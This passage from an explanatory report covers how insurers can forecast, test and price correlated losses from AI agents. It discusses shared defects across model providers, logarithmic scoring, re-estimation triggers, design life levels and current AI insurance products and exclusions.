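Spreading customers across providers helps only against defects confined to one provider. If the 5,000 customers were split equally between three providers with independent 1% risks, a defect would be three times as likely but would cost a third as much, and the 1-in-200 loss would fall from $5 billion to $1.7 billion. A flaw common to all three models, with a yearly chance of 0.6%, would raise the 1-in-200 loss back to $5 billion. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even across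 different providers.

Trout and colleagues list several ways that many companies using AI agents could suffer losses at once. A court ruling could expand liability for all of them, an attack method could work on all major models, or agents from different companies could set off each other's errors. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Trout and colleagues point out that developers fix flaws quickly, and that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. But a backup helps more with an outage than with a payment that an agent has already sent to the wrong account. So far, researchers have only demonstrated attacks on the technology as a whole, and these have not caused a major loss.

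In a simulation, the analyst should draw each shared event once and apply it to every customer exposed to it. The effect of a new release should also be drawn once and applied to all the model's users, because a change in its failure rate affects them all. This requires a record of which customers depend on which providers, clouds and tools. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks these dependencies across the market. Lists of possible events are easier to find. RAND identifies five mechanisms that could produce AI losses across several lines of insurance. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, describes six families of AI events.

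### Testing the forecast

Before seeing the outcome, an analyst should record the full forecast distribution, the period, the threshold, the rule for what counts as one loss, and how long to wait for late reports.

Scoring the whole distribution is better than comparing the outcome with the expected count, because that comparison ignores the forecast's uncertainty. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, so higher is better. The table shows this probability for two possible outcomes.

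| Forecast for the year | Probability of exactly 34 losses | Probability of exactly 51 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 12 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Poisson, mean 30 | 5.3% | 0.01% |
| Poisson, mean 51 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Negative binomial, mean 51, k = 3 | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The negative binomial forecast has the same mean as the one above it but allows for an uncertain trend. It scores better if 34 losses occur and worse if 51 do. Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the best average logarithmic score by stating the probabilities they believe, because exaggerating confidence worsens the score more when they are wrong than it improves it when they are right.

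For loss sizes, analysts often use the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the outcome and gives some credit for coming close. The score doesn't work for distributions with an infinite mean, so an insurer whose loss distribution has a tail index of 1 or less should apply it to the logarithms of the losses.

**Coverage checks** test whether outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges as often as they should. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% ranges, with the rest split equally above and below. The analyst can also record where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If eight quarterly outcomes in a row landed in the upper half, the forecast would probably be too low, because independent outcomes would do that by chance only once in 256 times. But the same error in the trend often affects several quarters, so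 eight high outcomes may be evidence of one mistake rather than eight.

**Artificial records with a known trend** let the analyst test the method without waiting for new losses. Suppose the analyst generates thousands of two-year records in which losses grow by 30% a quarter, as in the exponential fit. A constant-rate method that averages the last four quarters would forecast about 18 losses for the next year, when the true expected number is 51. Its 95% range would include the true value in fewer than one record in 10,000. The exponential model would do well on the same records because their losses grow exponentially. A fairer test would also include records in which growth stops, reporting improves or a release changes the rate. Artificial records can't reveal kinds of change the analyst didn't think to include.

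None of these tests provides much evidence about the far tail. If the true chance of exceeding the insurer's 1-in-200 loss were 2.5% a year instead of 0.5%, ten years would still pass without an exceedance 78% of the time, compared with 95% if the insurer's figure were right. At the 2.5% rate, the chance of seeing no exceedance would take almost 120 years to fall below 5%. Even one exceedance in ten years would be only about four times as probable under the higher risk as under the lower one.

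An insurer can still test the parts that determine the tail. If it expects 51 losses above $1 million, it should expect about three above $10 million if the tail index is 1.2, five if it is 1 and eight if it is 0.8. One year's count would be weak evidence, but several years of data or pooled data from several insurers could rule out one end of the range. The test doesn't cover losses above $1 billion, which may have different causes.

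### When to re-estimate

A fixed annual review is too slow if most customers could change models a month later. The insurer should decide in advance which events will prompt a new estimate, and which part of the forecast each event affects.

| Event | What to re-estimate first |
|---|---|
| Most customers move to a new model, or a provider withdraws an old one | Rate per use, and the weight on old data |
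| Someone publishes a way around a widely used safeguard | Chance that safeguards fail |
| Use grows by less than 10% or more than 60% in a quarter | Future exposure |
| A new law or claims code changes what companies report | Detection and reporting, before the trend |
| Customers become more concentrated on one provider | Size of shared losses |
| A loss occurs that no scenario covered | List of scenarios, and the tail |
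| A quarterly count is far outside the forecast | The whole model |

For the last event, the insurer has to choose a threshold. Under exponential growth, it expects 8.2 losses next quarter. If it re-estimated after a count of 16 or more, chance alone would trigger a re-estimate about 1% of the time. But if the true rate had doubled, the count would have only about a 57% chance of reaching 16 in the first quarter. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but cause more false alarms. Because the insurer doesn't know the expected count exactly, false alarms would be more common than 1%.

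Some insurance contracts effectively contain a trigger already. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A customer who switches models may have no cover until the insurer has assessed the new one. Trout and colleagues instead propose technical tests about every quarter and a full audit every year. The two approaches work best together, since quarterly tests can find gradual changes that no single event would reveal.

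After re-estimating, the insurer should keep the old forecast and score it up to the date of the change. Otherwise an analyst could replace every forecast that was about to fail, and the remaining ones would make the method look more accurate than it is.

### Reporting a risk that changes within the period

"A 1-in-200 loss" describes a constant risk well, but is ambiguous when the risk is rising. Hydrologists have the same difficulty with the 100-year flood. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, propose that engineers instead state the years in which a structure will be in use and the probability that the water exceeds a given level at some point in those years.

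In their hypothetical example, the typical size and the variability of the yearly floods at a dike both grow by 0.2% a year. The 5% design life level for 2015 to 2064 is 11.5 metres, which means the highest flood in those 50 years has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding that height. An engineer who assumed the climate would stay as it was in 2015 would have chosen 10.9 metres, which is too low. A dike in use from 2065 to 2114 would need 12.6 metres for the same protection.

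Rootzén and Katz also show why reporting the average wait until a flood isn't enough. For the 11.5-metre level, the average wait is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, even though the risk during the dike's planned life is the same in both cases. Another proposal was to report the level that floods should exceed once, on average, during the period. There is always about a 63% chance that at least one flood will exceed that level, which is far too high for a catastrophe.

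The same approach works for the invented insurer. With exponential growth and a tail index of 1, the coming year looks like this:

| Period | Expected losses above $1 million | Chance of a loss above $1 billion | Loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 8.2 | 0.8% | $1.6 billion |
| Second quarter | 10.7 | 1.1% | $2.1 billion |
| Third quarter | 13.9 | 1.4% | $2.8 billion |
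| Fourth quarter | 18.1 | 1.8% | $3.6 billion |
| Whole year | 51 | 5.0% | $10.2 billion |

The risk more than doubles between the first quarter and the last, which the annual figure of 5.0% doesn't show. The third column corresponds to what Rootzén and Katz call a risk plot, which shows how the probability of exceeding a fixed level changes over time. The last column corresponds to their constant risk plot, which shows how the level must change to keep that probability the same. They recommend the constant risk plot for risks that people can manage as they go, such as the water level in a dam. An AI insurer that can change its limits every quarter is in a similar position.

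An insurer that can't change its terms needs a figure for the whole contract. The design life level with a 5% probability is about $1.0 billion for a one-year contract and $3.9 billion for a two-year contract. Doubling the first year's expected losses would give only $2.0 billion for two years, because it ignores growth in the second year. Averaging over the insurer's possible trends and tail indices raises the one-year figure from $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. The insurer should report both one-year figures, since the first depends on one set of assumptions.

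Rootzén and Katz also propose the minimax design life level, for customers who care about the worst moment. It keeps the chance of an exceedance below a set limit in every year of the period. With quarters instead of years and a limit of 0.5%, the insurer's level is $3.6 billion, the same as the figure for the last quarter.

### How AI insurers price and limit cover now

The AI insurance market is small. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for standalone AI policies, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Its policy with Mosaic Insurance, launched in February 2026, has a starting limit of up to 15 million euros or dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce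 AI-specific insurance for developers*). The specialist Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation (FFNews, 2026, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M*).

These insurers have little claims history, so they rely on technical tests. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes Munich Re's product as a performance warranty that pays if a model falls below agreed accuracy thresholds or produces discriminatory outputs. Munich Re's *insure ai* calls this structure "parametric-like" because payment depends on an objective measure. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies such systems.

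Trout and colleagues outline how such tests could produce a price:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of shared losses. Attempts to break the system help estimate severity, tests under normal conditions help estimate the probability of failure, and the amount of AI use measures exposure. For the invented company from the first section, the first three terms give an expected loss of $400,000. If the adjustments add 50% and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is $750,000. The formula is a sketch that leaves out the insurer's running costs, and the tests are useful only if they resemble the customer's actual work.

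The adjustment for shared losses is the hardest to set. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* adds a separate charge for the tail:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here λ sets the size of the tail charge and is not the failure rate. For each of the 5,000 customers exposed to the shared defect, the expected loss is $10,000 and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is $200,000. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the premium is $32,000. The formula uses only each policy's own tail, so the premium would be the same if the 5,000 losses were independent. The paper therefore says that insurers also need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for shared losses.

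Gomes distinguishes two conditions. Premiums must exceed the expected loss by a margin, and reserves must cover a bad year with a chosen probability. The insurer would collect $160 million from the 5,000 customers, more than three times its expected loss from the defect, so it would easily meet the first condition. To meet the second at the 1-in-200 level, it would need another $4.8 billion. If investors wanted an extra return of 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost would be about $77,000 per policy, more than twice the premium.

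Low limits and exclusions avoid much of this cost. A $50 million limit makes the price of covering an ordinary loss much less sensitive to the tail. The average payment for a loss above $1 million is $3.7 million with a tail index of 1.2 and $6.9 million with an index of 0.8. Without the limit, the averages would be $6 million and infinite. For policies like these, an error in the trend matters more than an error in the tail index, because it could change the number of losses fourfold.

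Limits do less to control shared losses. A single failure that cost 5,000 customers $50 million each would cost the insurer $250 billion. Insurers therefore often exclude losses caused by large outages or by defects at the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach for now, but warn that without good technical logs, insurers often can't tell whether a loss came from the provider's model or the customer's own settings. The insurer then can't be sure that the exclusion will apply, and should keep some of those losses in its forecast.

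National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses for general business policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to Hindustan Times, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still under "silent" cover, which neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI. An insurer's forecast therefore needs to include more than its AI policies, because most of its AI losses could come from policies it priced without considering AI.

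IT-Online reports that Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but that its current claims would not put AI among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Cover is becoming available to smaller customers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. It covers losses including misdirected transactions and runaway usage charges. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times that the largest AI developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.
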